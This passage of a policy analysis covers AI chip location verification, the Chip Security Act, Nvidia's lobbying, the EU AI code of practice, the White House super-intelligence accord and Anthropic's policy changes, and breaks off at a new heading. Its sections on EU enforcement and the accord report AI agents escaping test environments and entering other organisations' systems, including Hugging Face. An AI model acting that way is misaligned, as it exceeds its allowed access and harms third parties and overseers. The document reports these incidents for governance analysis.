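Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method of verifying a chip's location. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a message from a known place. The chip proves its identity in its reply with a cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it, and the server measures the round-trip time, *t*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light.

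Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a signal, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

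A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and rarely take the shortest route, so most chips look farther away than they are. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters for *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that the test would separate exported chips that smugglers very probably hadn't touched from those worth investigating. The Commerce Department's export-control office had no list that separated chips this way.

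Without the key, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer on the chip's behalf. If only the chip can prove its identity, that computer has to forward the question to China and wait for the answer, which adds the delay that the landmark is meant to detect. Someone who copied the key out of the chip could still cheat.

Satellite positioning would not work, because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that the landmark method is accurate to about 50 miles. That accuracy would require a landmark close to every chip, since light makes the 100-mile round trip in about half a millisecond. Fist expected the method to show only which country a chip was in, which would be enough for most export rules.

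The method would be cheap. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia's sales in China alone were $17 billion in the year to January 2025, so the cost of compliance can't explain its opposition.

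### The bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Congress on 8 May 2025. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced a House version a week later. Under Cotton's bill, the Commerce Department would have had 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before its export. Companies with export licences would have had to report promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

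The bill would also have required the department to spend a year studying stronger measures, including "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing, and ways to alter how illegally obtained chips work. The department would then have had to require whichever measures it found appropriate. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, had wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

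Workload verification was the least developed part of the bill but the most relevant to an AI treaty, because it would let inspectors check whether anyone was using chips for a forbidden training run. Location verification would show them only where the chips were.

The bill's preamble offered chip makers something in return, suggesting that better security would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. In the Nash model described earlier, the firm would gain this by settling. But Nvidia could count on that gain only if it expected the government to keep the controls strict without a settlement, and in 2025 the government was relaxing them.

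### Pressure from two governments

Two months after the bill appeared, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a thorough review of their feasibility before Congress legislated. In its AI Action Plan, published the same month, the White House told the government to explore location verification, so the industry lacked the administration's support on this point.

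At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and said it was investigating whether the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, contained features that could track it or shut it down. Days later Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The company argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would also give hackers a way in, and cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government access to private calls and undermined trust in American equipment.

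This is a strong argument against a kill switch but a weak one against measuring a signal's delay, which doesn't disable a chip or read its data. Supporters of the bill immediately pointed this out. But Nvidia had some reason to treat the two together, since Foster had proposed both and Cotton's bill called for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips.

Nvidia's statement also had to persuade American legislators not to require tracking and Chinese customers that it was not already happening. Any concession to the legislators would have alarmed the customers, who had spent $17 billion in a year. Nvidia could point to China's investigation as evidence that buyers cared about tracking, which made the commercial danger easier to believe. Chemical companies never had this problem over the CWC, since most of the countries that bought their products were joining the treaty too.

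A treaty between the United States and China might therefore remove much of Nvidia's objection. If Beijing had agreed to location verification, Chinese buyers would have less reason to punish Nvidia for providing it. They might still object to landmarks that an American company or agency controlled.

### Deals made by name

While Congress considered a rule for all chip makers, the Trump administration made separate deals with a few companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor in AI chips, agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The payment applied only to these two companies and was not set by a general regulation.

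Later that year Nvidia fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, writes that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and that congressional leaders removed it from the annual defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. If Banks's figure is right, the campaign cost about 0.03 per cent of Nvidia's annual sales in China. Nvidia fits Olson's "group of one" well, since it did not need anyone else to share the cost.

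The lobbying may not have decided the fate of the GAIN AI Act. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the measure disappeared after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. The administration then allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share of the revenue. If the White House wanted those sales, it had its own reasons to oppose the act.

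The licences also named the buyers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 deliveries to China, so the approvals brought it little or no money.

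Such arrangements can make a government less willing to enforce its rules. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200 chips to China, the U.S. government would collect $2.5 billion, which it would lose by stopping the sales. In the Nash model, this loss adds to *e*, the cost to the state of punishing the firm, whatever the firm's market share.

The Commerce Department's older Validated End-User programme names particular companies, their sites and the goods they may receive without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the companies agree to let American officials review those sites. Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory makers, used the programme to supply their factories in China with American equipment. It comes close to trading access to American goods for inspection, one firm at a time, a deal the CWC never offered a chemical company.

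In August 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the status from the two companies' Chinese factories, and it later replaced the status with one-year approvals. The companies' strong position in high-bandwidth memory did not prevent this. The government could withdraw the status by changing a list, without asking Congress or another country.

### "Potentially infeasible"

In May 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, but by December it had built software that could. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* summarises a Reuters report that the software measures the delay between a customer's chips and Nvidia's servers and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia presented the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, and customers could choose whether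 to install it.

The optional tracking software is consistent with Nvidia's earlier statement, in August, that optional software under the user's control was not a backdoor. It also let the company meet some of the demand for tracking without imposing it on customers who disliked the idea, but a smuggler would not install it.

In March 2026 the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act again, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

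Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his word alone is not enough, but his account agrees with other evidence. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two sources, that Google already tracked the location of chips in its own data centres, and researchers have demonstrated the landmark method on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

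The SIA's statement may have been honest. The SIA speaks for many companies, some of which may not build identity keys into their chips as Nvidia does, and nobody had tested the method on millions of chips. But the SIA had asked for proof at a global scale before any requirement, and it's hard to see how anyone could have provided that without a requirement. Whatever the SIA intended, its opposition let Nvidia benefit from an argument that Nvidia did not have to make itself.

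This dispute bears on the idea that a regulator cannot easily check a dominant firm's claims because it has no similar firms to compare. Congress had no firm comparable to Nvidia, but it had a member who knew how to design chips, a large cloud company that tracked its own chips, and outside researchers with a working prototype. These were enough to cast doubt on any claim that tracking was impossible. They could not settle how long a reliable worldwide system would take to build, and Nvidia knew more about that than anyone else.

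### How the text changed

The bill became milder while the industry objected to it. The table compares Cotton's original with a marked-up House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, and with U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered for the defence bill.

| Term | May 2025 | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
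|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted methods | Location verification built into or added to the chip | Signals to landmarks, site audits, company certifications or others | The same, with more conditions on certifications |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
| Stronger measures after further study | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Required if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
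| Kill switches and changes to hardware | Not ruled out | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if other export rules fail to deal with competing foreign chips | Same, but only if tracking also burdens US competitiveness and conflicts with national security |

The study of workload verification had also been dropped by June 2026. Instead, the amendment began with a study of which tracking methods were feasible and cost-effective, much as the industry had requested in July 2025. The department would have 210 days to report to Congress and one year to issue a final rule.

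No published draft records who asked for which change. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, assumes in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pressure from the SIA lengthened the deadlines. The changes closely match the industry's complaints. For example, trade associations had said that some data centres have no outside network connection, and the July draft let those sites use audits. Some of the changes would have been sensible even if no company had asked for them, and the bill's supporters defend both the audits and the ban on kill switches.

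The audits may be a weak substitute. Rehman points out that the bill asks only for "periodic" ones, so an owner might know when to expect them. CWC inspectors also give notice of routine visits, but a chemical company can't move a reactor in that time, whereas a smuggler could probably move a rack of chips. By contrast, signals to landmarks can check a chip's location every day.

Adding audits and certifications was a concession to chip designers, but it also removed some of their power to delay the rule. The first version required a method that worked on the chips themselves, so a slow designer could have held up the rule. Under later versions, Commerce could send auditors to a foreign data centre or accept a statement from the company that ran it, without any new software from Nvidia.

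### Who benefits from the exemptions

The amendment exempts categories of companies, but several of these categories include only a few companies. Companies that make chips to other firms' designs, of which TSMC is the main one, have no duties under the tracking rules. The record contains no evidence that TSMC asked for this exemption. The drafters may have thought it pointless to regulate a factory that doesn't sell the chips or decide how they work.

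The certification route mostly helps the American hyperscalers. A company headquartered in the United States can attest that all its chips abroad are accounted for, if Commerce agrees that it keeps them under continuous and secure control. Amazon or Microsoft could do this for a data centre in Malaysia. A Malaysian competitor would first need Commerce to declare it reliable, or have to accept audits or signals. The rule could therefore give American companies an advantage over foreign rivals, even though it regulates both.

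The tracking rules also exclude chips inside the United States. This makes sense for a law against smuggling, but another country could not use the records to see what American companies were doing at home. A treaty with China would need a separate system for data centres in the United States, which hold most of the world's AI compute.

The amendment lets Commerce vary the security mechanisms it requires not only by category but also "by geographical region and by party". Congress would set a general rule, and officials could then give one company easier terms than another, based on factors such as the risk that its chips will end up in China. That may be good policy, since a cloud company with a clean record is a smaller risk than an unknown reseller. It also means that a large firm's lawyers might negotiate its most important terms with the department after the law passes.

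### The autumn of 2026

The bill had strong support before Nvidia's reputation suffered. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). By July legislators were moving to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill, a step China condemned (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and give Congress more control over them. The Match Act would press allies to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment.

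On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, already faced allegations that it had helped send restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's board to bring him back, which it did on 23 November. Huang has said he never believed the former executive was a spy, Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and the Chinese government called the espionage allegations unfounded.

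Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Even if it had, a company that can reach senior officials about an investigation of its customer has influence that a custom-chemicals maker would not expect to have.

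On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to testify, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, the tracking tool it had offered as an option a year earlier. Nvidia also accepted new Commerce rules on Chinese companies' use of chips outside China, and said it was confident that Congress and the administration could set appropriate export limits, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

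Nvidia said that the tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to read data from the chips and send it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chip, it also checks cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia did not give a start date for the requirement or explain how it would confirm locations during an audit, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company disclosed no penalties.

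A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia business partner that serves customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips. The new Commerce rules required licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. As the bill's supporters had promised in 2025, tracking had become a possible way to regain access to markets that the government was restricting.

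Huang reportedly accepted in closed-door House testimony that some Nvidia chips had reached China. Two days later, Eastland's sources said that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed had agreed to put all three bills in the defence package, and they described the changes as minimal. But makers of chipmaking equipment, such as the Dutch firm ASML, won a softer rule under which servicing machines in China would require American permission instead of being banned.

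Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December 2026 neither chamber had voted on the final package, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The package's text was not public, and it may differ from the June amendment because legislators circulated revised texts in November. Eastland describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the bill still allows alternatives to tracking.

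### Two Decembers

Nvidia was the dominant supplier of AI chips both in December 2025, when congressional leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act, and in December 2026, when they accepted three measures that would constrain it or its market. Industry concentration therefore can't explain the different results. The comparison is imperfect because a tracking rule costs Nvidia less than a limit on whom it can sell to. But the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks also sponsored, would limit sales too, and congressional leaders accepted it.

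In 2025 Nvidia was defending a Chinese market that had recently brought in 13 per cent of its sales. By late 2026 it was telling investors to expect nothing from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the quarter to October. By then it had much less to lose if Chinese customers distrusted its products, and keeping the trust of Congress mattered more.

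The White House had backed Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, but in November 2026 it added its own provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Trump still valued Nvidia enough to intervene over its chief executive. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said he thought the president would have to sign almost anything attached to the defence bill because he wanted its military spending.

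Nash's model treats the state as a single party, which fits this case badly. Nvidia did best with the executive branch, which could quickly grant a named company a licence on almost any terms, but those gains lasted only as long as the executive wanted them to. Congress did not offer terms to individual companies, and a general rule with bipartisan support was much harder for one company to stop, although the industry probably softened it.

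The scandal probably mattered most because it made defending Nvidia damaging for anyone who tried during the final negotiations. The company's size was a weakness here, because legislators who wanted to act on chip smuggling had one chief executive to summon, and his conduct became an argument for rules that will also bind AMD. No chemical executive in 1997 was prominent enough for a personal scandal to affect the CWC in this way.

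Nvidia is not responsible for the whole delay, since nineteen months is an ordinary wait for a bill and most bills never pass. If the defence package becomes law in December 2026 with a one-year deadline, exporters will have until about the end of 2027 to comply. Had Congress passed the original bill at once, it would have applied before the end of 2025. The industry helped add six months to the deadline and perhaps helped cause some of the remaining delay.

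Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip check for a valid licence before it runs, according to Infobae. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would have to choose which tracking methods to accept. By the time it chose, Nvidia's own tool would already be running on foreign customers' servers, and Nvidia would be operating the service that collects the data. Nvidia could therefore end up running much of the mandatory tracking it had opposed.

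## Frontier developers: terms settled with named companies

Nvidia's dispute over tracking has mostly been with one government, while the companies that build frontier models have made promises to the European Union, the White House and the public. None of these promises gives foreign inspectors access to a data centre, but they are the closest AI developers have come to bargaining over verification. Each company decided whether to accept outside checks, and several declined.

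The table compares two of the documents, drawing on the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and on Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

| Company | European code of practice, 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed |
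| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Signed one chapter of three | Signed |
| Meta | Declined | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not a signatory | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Chief executive attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Founder attended, did not sign |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed both documents in full. Sixteen other companies, most of them much smaller, signed the European code, but three leading Chinese developers, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, did not.

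### What it costs to refuse the European code

The EU's AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, on the European market. These companies must document their models and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk", must also manage those risks and report serious incidents.

The code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers, and the third, on safety and security, is for what the Commission calls the "small number of providers" with the most advanced models.

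Signing the code is voluntary but obeying the Act is not, so a company gains less by refusing to sign than it might seem. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that non-signers must show that they comply by other means and report their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It suggests a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in the code, so a company that rejects the code may still end up measuring itself against it.

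Non-signers can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. For signers, the Commission mainly checks that they keep to the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers were also expected to face smaller fines.

A week after the EU's AI Code of Practice came out, Meta announced that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties for developers (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright chapters harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). It must still show that it meets the legal duties those two chapters cover.

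Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the three frontier developers that signed the whole code used 74 per cent of the computing power of the leading five. xAI signed only the safety chapter, bringing that chapter's share to 84 per cent, and Meta, which refused to sign, used the remaining 16. A treaty with a coverage threshold of 90 per cent would have needed Meta. Meta's refusal changed how it has to prove compliance, but the AI Act still covers it.

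The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation has some merit, since companies that don't sign face extra scrutiny and their choice is therefore not entirely free. But a regulator that knows less about a company has an ordinary reason to ask it more questions. Signers can also withdraw at any time, so the code binds a company only for as long as it chooses to remain a signer.

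Meta does not object to every European code. In August 2026 it accepted a separate one on labelling AI-generated content (De Biase 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*). A company that faces several codes can choose the ones that burden it least.

The Act also has an exemption that a company can choose to qualify for. Article 53 excuses free and open models from some of the documentation if the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), the architecture and information on use. Meta has published the weights of a small model but kept its flagship closed. When it released a new model, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, it did not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote that this choice determines Meta's obligations under the Act.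 That is too strong if Muse Wonder counts as a systemic-risk model, because the exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) had pointed out a month earlier in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for failing to supply information. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined up to 30 per cent of its turnover, compared with 3 per cent, or €3 billion, for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. Refusing thus exposes a small developer to a proportionally larger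 fine than a very large one, although the Commission does not have to impose the maximum.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already described them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

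One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced developers. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

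The EU therefore deals with a concentrated industry and a dispersed one under the same law. It wrote to the smaller companies in bulk about the same omission, much as an official might write to chemical plants with missing declarations. It talked to the leaders separately. In May 2026 a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI had offered access while talks with Anthropic had not reached that point, according to KFGO. When one of two companies volunteers, the other has to explain why it hasn't, and a regulator that supervises few firms can use that pressure.

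Security incidents at the leading companies then gave the Commission more urgent questions to ask. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Anthropic later reported a fourth. Commission officials said that both companies had briefed them privately before going public, according to The Financial Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

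Private briefings were not enough, and on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen admits that the Commission learned of some cases from the press and says that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. That lack of knowledge is a problem for any regime that starts from declarations. A chemical company, by contrast, usually knows how much thiodiglycol it produces, even if it lies about the amount.

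Signing the code in full did not spare either company. Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. She did not name Meta, the one that refused to sign, among the companies that received the November questions, though it may have received the August ones. On this evidence, a company's recent conduct affects how much attention it gets at least as much as its signature does.

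### Tests, releases and who may look inside

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Some legal experts disagree, and the companies could take the question to court.

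If the experts are right, the gap matters a great deal for verification, because most proposals for an AI treaty depend on knowing what developers train before they release it. The EU would have its strongest powers only after a model reached the market or something went wrong.

Where the Act applies, the European Commission can do something close to an inspection. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules went further and mentioned the weights and the hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. Including the infrastructure could bring in a cloud company that runs the model on its machines but did not build it.

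A routine CWC inspection carries no stigma, so the owner of a chemical plant has little reason to fight it. The Commission, by contrast, would use these powers on a particular company, probably after an incident or an unsatisfactory answer. Each evaluation would look like an accusation, and with so few companies, everyone would know which one was being evaluated.

The Commission could evaluate models more routinely if it had the means. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that it is building its own secure test environments in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or have it recalled, but that would hurt European customers as well as the developer. By late November it was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories complained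 that the strictest duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor what its models can do, including whether they enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

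Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations.

Companies could refuse to sign with very little consequence. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD, two executives of the software company Palantir, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting and did not sign, and the accord sets no penalty for staying out. Signing probably placed little burden on companies either. The signers agreed to the outline of an audit but not to a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Six companies could hire six auditors who test different things, and nobody could compare the results.

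The Nash bargaining example suggests why the terms were so mild. The president had resisted calls for new safety rules, so the companies knew that without a voluntary accord there would probably be no federal rule. They still had reasons to sign. Three of them had just disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments, and the companies may have expected a later government to be less friendly.

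That could happen soon. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. If the new Congress wants a law, it could use the text of the accord, which six companies have already accepted. Those companies would find it awkward to call their own commitments unworkable.

An order Trump signed the same day also told officials to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. The definition could determine whom a later law covers, and six companies would be well placed to comment on it.

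The accord's main weakness for verification between countries is that its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, whereas the OPCW answers to governments. The audits may help the company find its mistakes, but they give foreign governments no information.

### Evaluators inside the company, and a promise withdrawn

Seventeen days before the accord, Anthropic had made a more demanding promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

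An evaluator who is permanently on site can see things that a visitor would miss. The inspectors who lived beside American and Soviet missile plants had the same advantage, but they worked for the other side, and neither country could replace them with people it liked better. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic by the company's consent is in a much weaker position.

The September accounts of the two pledges describe intentions, so they don't show whether any evaluator has started work. To judge the pledges, we would need to know who pays the evaluators, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish their findings without its permission. An evaluator who needed permission to publish would be useful to the company, but of little use to a rival and no use to a foreign government.

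Anthropic had weakened a different promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy used to say that Anthropic would pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a set level of capability. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes what replaced it as public goals that are explicitly not binding. The new version also introduced regular risk reports and outside review in high-risk cases. According to the news site Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

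Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a fair argument, and Schelling's whalers faced the same problem, but a pause that depends on having a lead is a very weak rule. If every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would have to pause at any time, and in a close race none would.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI drew a different conclusion from the same premise. They argued that if acting alone is too damaging for any company, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone, and that its efforts seemed weaker than its own reasoning implied. The chemical companies had pushed for such rules in the 1980s, when they asked for a treaty that would send inspectors into their competitors' plants as well as their own.

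Sofi also describes a job that Anthropic advertised for someone with at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, to test what its models could help a user make. Sofi compares this work to that of treaty verification officers. The comparison is slightly loose, since the employee would examine what a model can do, whereas an inspector examines what a plant has made. It is still useful for comparing who gives the orders, because the OPCW, despite its 193 member states and extensive expertise in chemical weapons, has no power to make Anthropic show it the results.

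### Thresholds that work as lists

Legislators have written rules for the same few companies without naming them. Illinois's SB 315 sets its threshold at more than $500 million in revenue. California's SB 53 combines the same revenue threshold with a computing threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

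These definitions are written as categories, like the CWC's tonnage thresholds, but any informed reader could name most of the companies they cover. A revenue threshold of $500 million is far below the revenue of the largest companies, unlike the example threshold of a million H100-equivalents, which fell almost exactly on Meta. If Illinois doubled its threshold to $1 billion, Google and Meta would still have more than a hundred times that revenue. The largest companies therefore have strong reason to contest the duties but not the threshold. Only a company with revenue near $500 million would care about the threshold, and such a company will usually have fewer lobbyists.

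Revenue and compute thresholds miss different developers. A laboratory funded by investors can train a frontier model before it has sold anything, so a revenue threshold would miss it. A compute threshold would cover that laboratory but might miss a developer that finds a way to get the same capability with less computation. A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies over time without any new vote, because developers keep using more computing power. By contrast, a seventh company would join the White House accord only if it chose to.

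A company in one of these categories can't decline the way Meta declined the code, but the laws require fairly little. California's law and parts of the EU's require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing risk, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties when it takes effect in 2027. Sofi points out that none of these laws specifically covers testing whether a model could help someone make weapons. Developers must describe their precautions, but they mostly judge for themselves whether those precautions work.

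### What Washington can do to one company

The US government has also pressured a single developer by means unrelated to inspection. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which discourages military contractors from using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

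The dispute was over how the government could use the models, so we cannot infer from it how Anthropic would respond to inspectors. But it shows that one AI company was prepared to refuse its own government on principle and accept the consequences. Anthropic could ask a judge to intervene, like the chemical companies that might have challenged a search in 1997. The dispute did not shut Anthropic out of later bargaining, since Amodei was one of the six executives who signed Trump's accord seven months later.

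In June 2026, US restrictions suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. The US had lifted the restrictions by 14 July, when a European Parliament committee questioned an Anthropic employee about American control over access, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

The suspension weakens one comparison with the banks. HSBC's foreign business helped it refuse the British government in 2008, but selling abroad doesn't protect an AI developer in the same way if its own government can cut off its foreign customers. In the Nash example, that power makes the firm's loss from refusing much larger than any fine.

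It also complicates European supervision. The Commission might want to evaluate an American model that the US government has barred foreigners from using. If the Commission demanded access and the US government forbade it, the developer would probably obey the government that controls its headquarters. Member states have also seen some of the effects of ordering a model off the market, since losing access to Anthropic's models would affect European customers in much the same way under a European order as under an American one.

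### One by one, or through an association

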